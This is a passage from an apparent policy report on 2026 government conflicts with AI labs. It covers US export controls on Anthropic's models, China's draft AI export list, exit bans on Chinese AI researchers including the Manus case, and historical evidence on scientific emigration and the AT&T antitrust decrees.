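The hardest objection for the government to answer is that using a model online may not be an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote access to software in the cloud was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

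Commerce could answer that access can eventually transfer the technology, because foreign labs can copy much of a model's ability by distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds a weakness in this argument. The deemed-export rule excludes finished programs, even though programmers can sometimes work backwards from them to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing a program a deemed export, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make giving access to a model one either.

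The government's legal case was strongest for the staff clause, at least as it applied to foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because giving them access probably does release the technology. That clause was also the part of the order that most directly hindered repairs.

A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the case was no longer urgent, but the legal question stayed open. BIS took a safer route in its November rule on data centres, described earlier, which required licences for chips sent to the data centres but not for using those chips remotely.

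### A voluntary system with a threat behind it

The order gave the government more leverage over every American lab. When a congressman asked what would make the next lab cooperate with the voluntary testing in Trump's June 2 executive order, Kessler replied that labs now knew BIS could restrict a model's distribution if they did not follow the testing process.

Another American developer was already limiting its release at the government's request. On June 26 it offered its new models first to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials, according to Mayer Brown. It called this a short-term step towards a wider release. The developer agreed to the delay, but the Anthropic order two weeks earlier had given it an obvious reason to agree.

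Besides losing sales, Anthropic faced a risk to its public share offering, for which it had recently filed. Bove notes that the possibility of another shutdown could deter investors. Lutnick's June letters do not give general criteria for when he would use the power again.

### China's draft controls

Chinese officials were discussing similar limits around the same time. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from July 8, describes a month of meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The Ministry of Commerce led the talks, which covered limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open. According to one of Reuters' anonymous sources, officials also considered making leaks of AI technology a national security offence and restricting who could fund AI start-ups.

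On October 16 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies to add to the country's export controls, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exporting 14 of them and restrict the other 26, which companies could still export if they followed the rules.

*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) summarises an explanation of the draft rules by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. The draft would ban exports of large models trained on China's "core data" and restrict models trained on "important data", whatever their size. It would also ban exports of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) built mainly for defence, critical information infrastructure or core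 government work. For other large models, the draft uses three thresholds: more than 10²⁶ operations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models.

Meituan's LongCat 2.0, with 1.6 trillion parameters and about 10²⁵ training operations, would fall well below the first two thresholds. At the same speed, the 50,000 Chinese chips that trained it would need about eleven months to reach 10²⁶ operations. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it would exceed the size threshold. The capability threshold is harder for a lab to plan around because it also depends on what competitors release. Kimi K3 slipped to ninth in September, and two more strong releases by other companies could then have pushed it out of the top ten.

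The draft exempts online access, including through apps and websites, even when the model is on the list, but it covers licensing a model to a foreign company or installing it on foreign servers. The American order, by contrast, barred Anthropic from even answering a foreigner's question without a licence.

| | US order of June 12 | China's October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Private letter to one company | Public list for all companies |
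| What it covers | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 23 AI technologies, including large models, agents and computing clusters |
| Foreigners using a model online | Licence required | Exempt |
| Transferring a model abroad | Licence required | Banned or restricted for listed models, with automatic licences for open-source releases |
| Notice | None | Comments accepted until November 15 |
| Status in December 2026 | Lifted on June 30 | Apparently still a draft, though companies must already register some transfers |

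The official reasons resemble Washington's. Chan (2026) reports concern about "misuse and abuse" of the technology in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, and analysts quoted by Global Times wanted to keep core technologies from leaving the country. The commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it does not target any specific country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). A country that has put public money and sensitive data into its AI industry also understandably wants to know where the results go.

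Chinese labs have won foreign users largely with cheap open-weight models. Requiring official permission for the next version could make these models less appealing, even if officials always grant it. The government seems aware of this risk. On October 22, six days after the draft appeared, Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could release models openly and license them abroad. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that foreigners could already use DeepSeek's models, so the approval mostly concerned transfers of the technology itself.

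The two companies registered under a requirement that has applied to some transfers since October 16, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). The list is still a proposal, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final version by early December. The only known effects on the two labs so far are some paperwork and a delay of less than a week, too little to count as a serious conflict. That could change if the ministry refuses a registration or if labs start keeping their best models closed to avoid registering.

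### What other countries lost

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, argue that the June order demonstrated a danger that had been theoretical. Foreign businesses and governments lost access without warning and usually had no remedy under their contracts. Buying through a large cloud company did not help, because Anthropic had to withdraw the models everywhere.

The British MP Al Carns complained that British hospitals had been piloting a model that a foreign government had switched off. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country that depends on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". In India, Kohli (2026) wrote in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* about businesses around the world that had built their work on a model that then became unavailable.

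Such accounts probably exaggerate the immediate damage. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it, and its users could return to the older Claude models they had used the week before. Cyber defenders abroad probably lost more, because Mythos 5 took longer to return. On July 8, a week after Fable 5 had returned worldwide, Mythos 5 was still available only to some American organisations.

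Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the incident should not be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. Americans lost the models too, which supports his reading. But a hospital in Lyon has the same problem whether or not Washington intended it, and the approved list of June 26 put American organisations first.

### National models and open-weight insurance

Most countries cannot realistically build a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and that a single large training run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Algorithms improve quickly enough that a determined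 government can build something like the best model of a year earlier, but its adversaries may have a better one by then.

Many national programmes also depend on the country they are meant to protect against. About 70 percent of the projects in one index have a foreign partner, usually American. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly committed about $148 billion to AI since early 2024, but it relies on American chips and accepted limits on its cooperation with China to get them.

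This movement began before the June order. Britain launched the investment phase of its £500 million Sovereign AI Unit in April, the European Commission proposed its technological sovereignty package earlier in June, and Canada published its AI strategy the week before the shutdown. The order may have made such spending easier to defend, but nobody has shown how much spending it added. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation, where Europe built Galileo because the United States could deny even its allies access to GPS. Galileo took many years and cost billions of euros, so a comparable response in AI would barely have begun by December.

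Open-weight models are a cheaper form of insurance, because no government can switch off a copy that someone has already downloaded. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments keep such copies, with enough computers to run them, and regularly practise switching to them. They put the cost at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Running a model is harder than downloading it, and Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3.

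Kimi K3 would also be a weaker replacement for some security work. British and American government testers ran it on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network. It reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models averaged 28.5 steps and completed six or seven runs. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller difference. Much everyday defence, such as sorting alerts or reviewing code, does not need the best model.

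The insurance is also politically vulnerable because the best open-weight models are Chinese. China's draft could limit the release of later versions, and in July Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. A saved copy remains usable, but it falls further behind with each new release.

### Did customers move?

A foreign customer who fears another order from Washington gains little by switching from Anthropic to OpenAI or Google, because Commerce could send either of them the same letter. Chinese models, or models the customer runs itself, are safer alternatives. The Pentagon's exclusion moved work to other American labs, whereas the June order, if it moved customers at all, had more potential to move them out of the American industry.

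CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, wrote that Chinese competitors were gaining ground. That may be true, but Chinese models were already spreading because they were cheap and increasingly capable. Showing that the order caused any gain would require each model's usage figures by country for the weeks before, during and after the shutdown, and these do not appear to be public.

In a survey of founders backed by the investment firm Y Combinator, nearly half of the companies that responded ran most of their live work on open-weight models, mainly on their own hardware or with American hosting companies. This is the most relevant figure available. Woodward and Rogoyski cite it from a July letter by the Little Tech Association, which represents start-ups and was lobbying for access to open models. The survey shows that open-weight models were already a practical alternative for many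 young companies. But it covers only one point in time, so it cannot show whether any company had switched because of the order or went back to Claude in July.

Even good data might show little change, because the shutdown was short, Anthropic's older models still worked, and large organisations take months to change suppliers. For the first week after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic also let customers on its main subscriptions use up to half their weekly allowance on the model, which would have raised usage even if they trusted the company less. A lasting effect would be easier to see in contracts signed later in the year, especially if foreign buyers added a second supplier or a Chinese open-weight model as a backup while keeping Claude for daily use.

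## People: exit bans, relocation and emigration

A lab may permanently lose a researcher who takes a job in another country, whereas a lost customer can return within days. Senior researchers also know things that aren't in any paper, such as which training methods failed and how to rescue a training run that has gone wrong. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes an analyst who calls this knowledge the "tacit layer" and expects it to stop moving between the two countries as both make cross-border careers harder.

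Conflict can change three flows of people. Staff may move between labs in the same country, so one lab loses their knowledge but the country keeps it. They may emigrate, in which case the country loses them and another usually gains them. Others may never come, such as students who choose a different country, emigrants who decide not to return, and founders who start their companies abroad. Employers have no record of people who never applied, so researchers have to estimate their number by comparing groups.

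### Why an exit ban can backfire

An exit ban immediately stops a lab's current researchers from leaving the country, but its effect on recruitment comes later and is harder to see. Suppose a country's labs lose 50 senior researchers a year to foreign employers and hire 80 from abroad. A complete ban would keep the 50, but if it also deterred more than 50 of the 80 from coming, the labs would end up with fewer senior researchers than they would have without the ban.

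Those numbers are invented, but China's labs do recruit from abroad. Wu Yonghui left Google to lead AI research at ByteDance in 2025, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent the same year. Anyone considering such a move now has to consider that they might not be able to leave again. A ban also gives ambitious young engineers a reason to go abroad before they become important enough for officials to notice. Bloomberg raises this risk in *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), carried by ThePrint. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) quotes Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, as saying that in keeping talent "carrots are more important than sticks".

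The case for an exit ban is that a single employee can take valuable knowledge abroad. An engineer who knows how an unreleased model works could save a foreign competitor months of experiments in a few conversations. Chinese officials also fear that a foreign government might detain an executive as a bargaining chip, a plausible fear given that Canada arrested Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, at Washington's request in 2018.

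Exit bans also harm recruitment less if a lab hires mostly at home. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of about 200 researchers who had co-authored DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. Losing future recruits with American experience would hurt DeepSeek, but the lab could survive it.

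### Manus

The best-documented case of a state stopping AI founders from leaving is that of Manus, a company that makes an AI agent of the same name. The agent runs on models that other companies trained, so Manus is not a frontier lab. But it tried nearly every way a Chinese start-up can leave China, and Beijing reversed the last one.

Xiao Hong and his co-founders started the company in China in 2022 as Butterfly Effect. Its first product was a browser extension that gave users access to several AI models (Deutscher, 2026, *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*). The Manus agent came out in March 2025, and videos of it carrying out long tasks spread quickly. The following month, the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company.

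The Decoder's *The startup behind Manus AI shuts down its entire China team* says that the founders then reportedly moved to Singapore in May. By June 18 one of them, Zhang Tao, had told a conference there that the city was the company's headquarters, according to City News Service's *China's AI agent Manus relocates HQ to Singapore*. A holding company in the Cayman Islands and an operating company in Singapore replaced the old structure centred on Beijing. UTS (2026), an analysis from the University of Technology Sydney, says that 40 core engineers out of a staff of 120 moved to Singapore and the rest of the staff lost their jobs.

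Manus had good commercial reasons to move to Singapore. American rules largely bar investment in Chinese AI, and *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026) mentions a report that the US Treasury was examining Benchmark's investment in the company. As a Singaporean company, Manus could also hope to buy advanced Nvidia chips.

Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying Manus, reportedly for about $2 billion. The purchase closed on December 29 (Mandal, 2026, *Singapore-Based Manus Is Independent Again*). Meta said that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would end its operations in China. In January, Chinese authorities said they would investigate whether the deal was legal.

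In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top planning agency, summoned Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Both lived in Singapore. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to the Financial Times. Asia Business Daily's *China Pressures 'Second DeepSeek' Manus After Meta Acquisition* reports that three people described the summons to the Financial Times, but only two described the ban. At a briefing on March 26, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry said they were unaware of the matter, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026).

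On April 27 the commission prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and ordered the parties to withdraw from it. The commission's one-line statement gave no reasons and did not name Meta, according to the Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

Beijing had a serious argument that Chinese rules on technology exports and foreign takeovers should still apply to the company. Engineers in China had created the product, and the company had moved its headquarters only about six months before it agreed to the sale. If relocating were enough to escape the rules, any start-up could do the same. The commerce ministry had said in January that companies involved in technology exports, data transfers and cross-border acquisitions must comply with Chinese law.

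Meta replied that the transaction "complied fully with applicable law". By April, Manus employees had joined Meta's AI team and earlier investors had received their money. Gordon doubts that Manus was particularly strategic and suggests that officials acted because its attempt to become Singaporean was so obvious. He also notes that Beijing routinely stops people from leaving while it investigates them, so the ban on the founders may have been ordinary procedure. The ban was still severe for two men whose alleged offence concerned the paperwork of a company sale. Because the commission published no reasons, other founders cannot tell which part of the deal to avoid.

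The sale took about four months to undo. Meta cut Manus staff off from its internal data systems at the beginning of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). In August a group of former investors, including Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG, bought the company back for $2 billion. Benchmark did not take part. Tencent acquired Benchmark's former stake and became the largest shareholder, according to a person close to Manus cited in Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). By early September the original founders were running Manus as an independent company again, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

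The dispute does not seem to have slowed Manus much. Mandal cites a June report that the company's annualised revenue had risen from about $100 million when Meta bought it to between $400 million and $500 million. In October Manus raised more than $500 million from investors led by Boyu Capital, a Chinese private equity firm, at a reported valuation of $4 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, the stakes investors bought for $2 billion in August were worth up to $3.5 billion by October. Meta missed out on that gain and built its own agent.

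Beijing moved ownership of Manus from an American company to mostly Chinese investors, and China may also gain a product. Manus had given up its home market, but 凤凰网's *Manus创始人肖弘：Manus早于Codex和Claude cowork出现* (2026) reports that a version for mainland China is in preparation. It is not clear whether the founders, Xiao and Ji, can travel again.

Writers disagree about how other founders will respond. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* describes a chilling effect on founders and investors who had relied on the "Singapore strategy". Gordon expects some founders to start their companies abroad. Both could be right, since a company with a Chinese product and staff now has more reason to stay, while an engineer with only an idea has more reason to leave before building anything. These early departures would harm China more, and they would not appear in a list of blocked deals.

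### Passports and permissions

Travel limits on staff who are not under investigation began before the Manus case. Chinese state companies have long held the passports of senior executives, and officials have restricted travel by nuclear scientists and prominent academics. DeepSeek was the first private AI lab where the press reported similar limits. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* says that DeepSeek staff began surrendering their passports in March, shortly after the company's R1 model became famous. The article gives the year as 2026, but it must have been 2025, because R1 came out that January. Around that time, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States but had not banned them from going.

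On May 26, 2026, Bloomberg reported that officials had extended travel restrictions to private companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek. People whom the government considers strategically important, whatever their seniority or employer, now need approval before travelling abroad. Some previously had to report their travel plans but did not always need permission. Officials have notified founders, researchers and executives of the restrictions.

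All of this comes from anonymous sources. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's questions, and nobody has said how many people are on the list. The Next Web reports that top engineers at several private companies are also being asked to hand in their passports. Bloomberg's article, as republished by ThePrint, mentions passport collection only at state companies and among party officials, so the requirement to ask permission is better supported than the collection of passports at private companies.

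The rules have since become stricter. China's outbound investment regulations, in force since July 1, limit sending technical staff abroad in connection with prohibited exports, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. Exit rules that took effect on September 15 allow bans on people whom officials judge a danger to industrial or technological security, as AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports. Later that month, 星島日報's *中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批* (2026) reported that immediate relatives of some AI leaders also needed approval to leave the country, even for short trips. Engineers are much more likely to return from a conference abroad if their spouse and children are in China.

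The labs may not object to travel restrictions. An employer loses some freedom to send staff to customers and conferences, but foreign companies also find it harder to hire those staff away. DeepSeek may have welcomed the restrictions. If so, the burden falls on its researchers, and the policy would lead to conflict between the government and the lab only later, if recruits start to refuse offers.

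Exit bans also don't stop researchers from moving to domestic rivals. Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek's V2 model, moved to the phone maker Xiaomi and now leads its work on large models. If ambitious researchers cannot work abroad, Chinese companies may compete harder for them, which would spread DeepSeek's knowledge among Chinese labs while keeping it inside the country.

### Staff reactions to the Pentagon dispute

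The American government has not stopped AI researchers from leaving the country, although its June export order briefly barred Anthropic's foreign staff from using the company's newest models. The Pentagon dispute affected employees mainly by changing their opinions of their employers.

In late February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their companies to join Anthropic in refusing to let their AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or killing without human oversight. A few hundred people signed before Hegseth's deadline. Within days there were nearly 900 signatories, close to 800 from Google and about 100 from OpenAI. Other technology workers signed a separate letter asking the Pentagon to withdraw the designation.

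Resignations were much rarer. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned on March 7 over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation. Max Schwarzer, an OpenAI vice-president of research, left for Anthropic the same week, but said he wanted to return to hands-on research. A handful of departures could hardly have slowed a company with thousands of employees, though losing a team leader matters more than losing most other employees.

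Staff protests can still change what a company does. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire, and other suppliers took over the work. In 2026 OpenAI kept its agreement but within days added wording against domestic surveillance, after criticism from the public and its own staff.

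Anthropic was already winning the competition for staff before the dispute, so it is hard to tell whether the dispute helped it recruit. The venture firm SignalFire's *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. For Google DeepMind the ratio was nearly eleven to one. Anthropic had also kept 80 percent of its staff two years after hiring them, against 67 percent at OpenAI. A researcher who joined Anthropic in March 2026 was therefore following a pattern established well before the dispute. Showing an effect would require evidence that the ratios rose after February, and a way to separate the Pentagon's part in this from the appeal of Anthropic's models and its approaching share sale. The moves that became public were between American labs, so those people stayed in the American industry.

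### The China Initiative and American science

An earlier American campaign provides better data on people who leave and people who never come. In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft for China. Some cases involved real spying, such as that of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer whom a jury convicted in 2021 of trying to steal jet engine technology from GE Aviation. But many cases concerned academics who had not disclosed Chinese funding or appointments, and some failed. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. The department ended the initiative in February 2022.

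*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. About 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States. Of those who had received federal grants, 45 percent avoided applying for them. Worried scientists were probably more likely to respond, so these percentages may be higher than the true figures for all such scientists.

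The same team counted actual departures by identifying scientists who began their careers at American institutions and later published from addresses abroad. About 900 scientists of Chinese descent left in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021. The share who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48 to 67 percent. Departures had been rising for years before 2018, as China built better laboratories and the number of Chinese scientists in America grew. The pandemic also disrupted the last two years of the data. The initiative probably sped up the trend but can't account for all of it.

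*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon, Murciano-Goroff and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence on people who never came. It uses CVs and publication records to compare ethnically Chinese scientists with others in a difference-in-differences design. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 percent less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did attend became 4 percent less likely to stay after graduating. In both cases they became more likely to go to other English-speaking countries. These estimates are more convincing than the departure counts because the period ends before the pandemic, but they include the effects of the general worsening of relations since 2016 as well as those of the initiative.

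Scientists who stayed also produced less. Flynn and colleagues estimate that hostility towards Chinese people cut the output of ethnically Chinese scientists in America by 2 to 6 percent. Jia, Roberts, Wang and Yang (2024) studied a related campaign of investigations by the National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of American medical research. They compared scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues elsewhere abroad, using publications by more than 113,000 scientists from 2010 to 2021. Once the investigations began, the first group's output fell relative to the second's, even though only a small number of scientists were ever investigated. The fall was largest in the fields that had depended on Chinese collaboration.

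The China Initiative targeted individuals, mostly in universities, rather than a lab that was resisting a government demand. It resembles a dispute with a lab in that the state frightened many more people than it accused. It also affected AI directly. Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision specialist, left the University of California, Los Angeles, for Beijing in 2020. The Australian Institute of International Affairs attributes his move to both generous Chinese funding and American suspicion of him, but how much each contributed is unknown.

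### What receiving countries gain

Whether emigration adds to total progress or only moves it between countries depends partly on how emigrants affect the people around them. In April 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from German universities, and many went to the United States. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, compared US patents from 1920 to 1970 in émigré chemists' research fields with those in other German chemists' fields. After 1933, patenting by US inventors rose 31 percent more in the émigrés' fields.

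The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow in America, so the economists ran a second analysis based on the fields of all the chemists the Nazis dismissed, wherever they ended up. They again found a substantial increase. Most of the increase came from inventors who were new to these fields, not from greater output by those already there. Some of the newcomers would presumably have invented something else, so the 31 percent figure, like the investment gap after China's crackdown, may overstate the total effect.

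Soviet mathematicians are a less encouraging example. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, found that American mathematicians whose work overlapped with that of the new arrivals published less after 1992. The émigrés' output roughly filled the gap, so American mathematics as a whole did not grow much. University posts and journal pages were limited, and newcomers took some that Americans would otherwise have had. In AI the scarce resource is computing power. A researcher who moves to a lab with spare chips can add to the world's progress, but one who joins a lab where chips are short may mostly displace a colleague's experiments.

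Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares German university science departments that lost staff to the Nazi dismissals with departments that lost buildings to Allied bombing. Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations, four times the effect of losing 10 percent of its facilities. The bombed departments recovered, but those that lost scientists lagged for decades. If AI labs are similar, a conflict that drives out researchers should do more lasting damage than one that delays chips, though a frontier lab depends far more on its equipment than a 1930s chemistry department did.

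These cases are relevant to emigration but otherwise have little in common with a dispute over contracts or export licences. Nazi persecution left scholars almost no choice but to leave, while most people at a lab in conflict with its government can keep their jobs. The 31 percent figure is therefore not a reliable forecast for AI.

### Qian Xuesen

The United States removed Qian Xuesen, a leading rocket engineer, from its defence work, held him for five years and then released him to China. Qian had come from China to study in 1935, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory at the California Institute of Technology, and advised the US military on rockets during the Second World War. In June 1950 the government withdrew his security clearance because it suspected he had been a Communist, which he denied.

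When Qian tried to leave for China that summer, officials seized his papers and detained him for about two weeks. They then confined him to the Los Angeles area until 1955, partly so that his military knowledge would go out of date. The government imposed this exit ban while also barring him from the work he was best at, so for five years neither country had the full benefit of his skills. President Eisenhower's administration let him go during talks in which China released captured American airmen.

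Qian took charge of China's new missile research academy in 1956. China launched its first ballistic missile in 1960, tested a missile with a nuclear warhead in 1966 and put a satellite into orbit in 1970. The first missile was a copy of a Soviet design, and thousands of other engineers worked on the programme. But China had very few people who had run a large rocket project, so Qian mattered far more to China than to the United States, whose missile programme carried on without him.

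Qian's case is closer to a modern dispute than the German one, because his employer wanted to keep him and the state overruled it. His case suggests that the harm from losing a person depends on how scarce their skills are in the country that receives them. A leading AI researcher who returned to China today would join thousands of capable colleagues and would probably make less difference than Qian did.

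### Yandex and Nebius

In Russia, an entire company, Yandex, split up. It ran the country's leading search engine, taxi service and AI research through a Dutch parent company listed on Nasdaq in New York. The Russian state had been tightening its hold on Yandex for years, and after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 the company could not satisfy both Moscow and its Western investors. Nasdaq halted trading in its shares. The European Union sanctioned Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, and he resigned as chief executive. In 2023 he publicly condemned the invasion.

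Yandex's Dutch parent sold the Russian business to a group of Russian investors in July 2024 for 475 billion roubles, then worth a little over $5 billion. Russian rules required sellers from "unfriendly" countries to give a discount of at least half. The business had produced more than 95 percent of the group's revenue. The parent kept a few young companies, a data centre in Finland and about 1,300 employees, many of them engineers who had left Russia. It renamed itself Nebius and now rents out computing power for AI. In September 2025 Microsoft agreed to buy $17.4 billion of capacity from it over several years.

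Nebius is the clearest example of people from a national champion rebuilding a business abroad. Its engineers knew how to run large computing systems just as Western demand for such systems soared. Nebius could also buy Nvidia chips, which companies in Russia could not legally buy. Russia therefore lost less than Nebius's success suggests, because the same engineers would have achieved less in Moscow.

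Russia's digital minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, had left the country that year and not returned. Most were reacting to war and the threat of conscription. A dispute over usage limits or chips would push far fewer people out. Because of Western sanctions, Russia's weakness in frontier AI also cannot be attributed to its government's treatment of Yandex alone. Still, Chinese companies with holding companies abroad could split much as Yandex did. Moonshot and others are reportedly considering moving their legal homes back to mainland China, which would make such a split harder.

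### Where top AI researchers work

The best-known count of AI talent is the *Global AI Talent Tracker* by MacroPolo, a former think tank on China's economy. It sampled researchers whose papers were accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and treated them as roughly the top fifth of the field. It counted the country where they earned their undergraduate degree as their country of origin.

| Roughly the top 20 percent of AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
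|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |

The American share fell mainly because China was training many more researchers and employing more of them at home. The United States still employed 57 percent of about the top 2 percent of researchers in 2022, while China employed 12 percent. The data are old, and they miss people at labs that publish little, which now include the leading American ones. Future counts may be even less reliable. Gordon reports that NeurIPS briefly banned submissions from Chinese companies under American sanctions in March 2026, and that Chinese organisations called for a boycott before the conference reversed the decision.

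Most Chinese AI researchers who settle in the United States stay there. The Carnegie Endowment's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) followed 100 Chinese researchers from the 2019 sample who were then at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still there, 10 had moved to Chinese institutions and 3 had gone elsewhere. The China Initiative, which ran for about half of that period, did not drive most of this group away.

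The Next Web reports that the movement of AI talent to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017. It gives no source alongside the figure and does not explain who counts as AI talent. A drop this large must have several causes, including the pandemic, tighter visa rules and better jobs in China. If the figure is even roughly right, the number of top researchers in America will hold up for some years, then decline as those already there retire or leave without enough newcomers to replace them.

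## Know-how: antitrust cases that spread a champion's technology

A government can order a company to share its technology with everyone, which spreads know-how more widely than a researcher moving to one new employer. An antitrust case can therefore raise total progress if other firms gain more than the champion loses. The state can give those firms the right to use the champion's inventions, as the US government did with the telephone company AT&T in 1956, or stop the champion from keeping their products off the market, as it did with AT&T in 1984. Economists have measured what happened to innovation after both cases.

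### The 1956 decree

In the 1950s AT&T controlled about 85 percent of local telephone facilities in the United States and nearly all long-distance ones. Its local operating companies bought their equipment from AT&T's manufacturer, Western Electric, which relied on research at Bell Laboratories (Bell Labs). Physicists at Bell Labs had invented the transistor in 1947. In January 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split the manufacturer into three competing companies.

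The Defense Department opposed the split because it depended on Bell Labs for military research. It helped AT&T get the case frozen during the Korean War, and the defense secretary later wrote that losing Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. AT&T kept Western Electric. In return, it had to stay out of every business except telecommunications and license its 7,820 existing patents, about 1.3 percent of all US patents in force, for free. It could still charge reasonable royalties on later patents.

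Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured how much other companies then built on AT&T's inventions. A new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, so they counted citations. They compared 4,533 AT&T patents published before 1949 with 70,180 other patents from the same years and technology classes that had received equally many citations by 1949. The two groups kept pace with each other until 1954. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited each AT&T patent about 0.135 times a year, and the comparison group implies that the figure would have been 0.115 without the decree:

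(0.135 − 0.115) ÷ 0.115 ≈ 17 percent

The increase began a year before the decree, probably because AT&T had offered to license its patents in mid-1954 and the press reported on the negotiations in May 1955. A general boom in AT&T's fields is unlikely to explain the increase, because four large companies that already had the right to use AT&T's patents, including General Electric and RCA, did not start citing them more.

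Start-ups and individual inventors increased their citations of AT&T's patents by 32 percent, and larger, older companies by only about 6 percent. Before the decree, AT&T had preferred to swap licences, and small firms had few patents to offer. AT&T built less on its own patents after 1955, but the decline was less than a third of the increase elsewhere.

The total effect was modest, at around 1,000 extra citations. Watzinger and colleagues value the resulting patents at up to $5.7 billion, on the generous assumption that none of those inventions would otherwise have existed. They also report a much larger long-run effect. In narrow technology categories containing at least one of the free patents, total patenting rose about 25 percent relative to similar categories. But that gap began to widen in 1953, before AT&T offered anything, so some of it may reflect the general growth of electronics,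 which makes the 17 percent estimate more reliable.

The economist Arnold Kling quotes the objection that cancelling patents nearly always helps other inventors in the short run, but that companies fund research because they expect to own patents. This objection would apply to any such decree. AT&T's research did not shrink after 1956, and the staff of Bell Labs grew from 10,000 in 1955 to 12,000 in 1960. But AT&T was a regulated monopoly whose permitted profits rose with its investment, and the free licences covered only past patents. A company with no guaranteed profit might well have cut its research.

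### Why telephones did not gain

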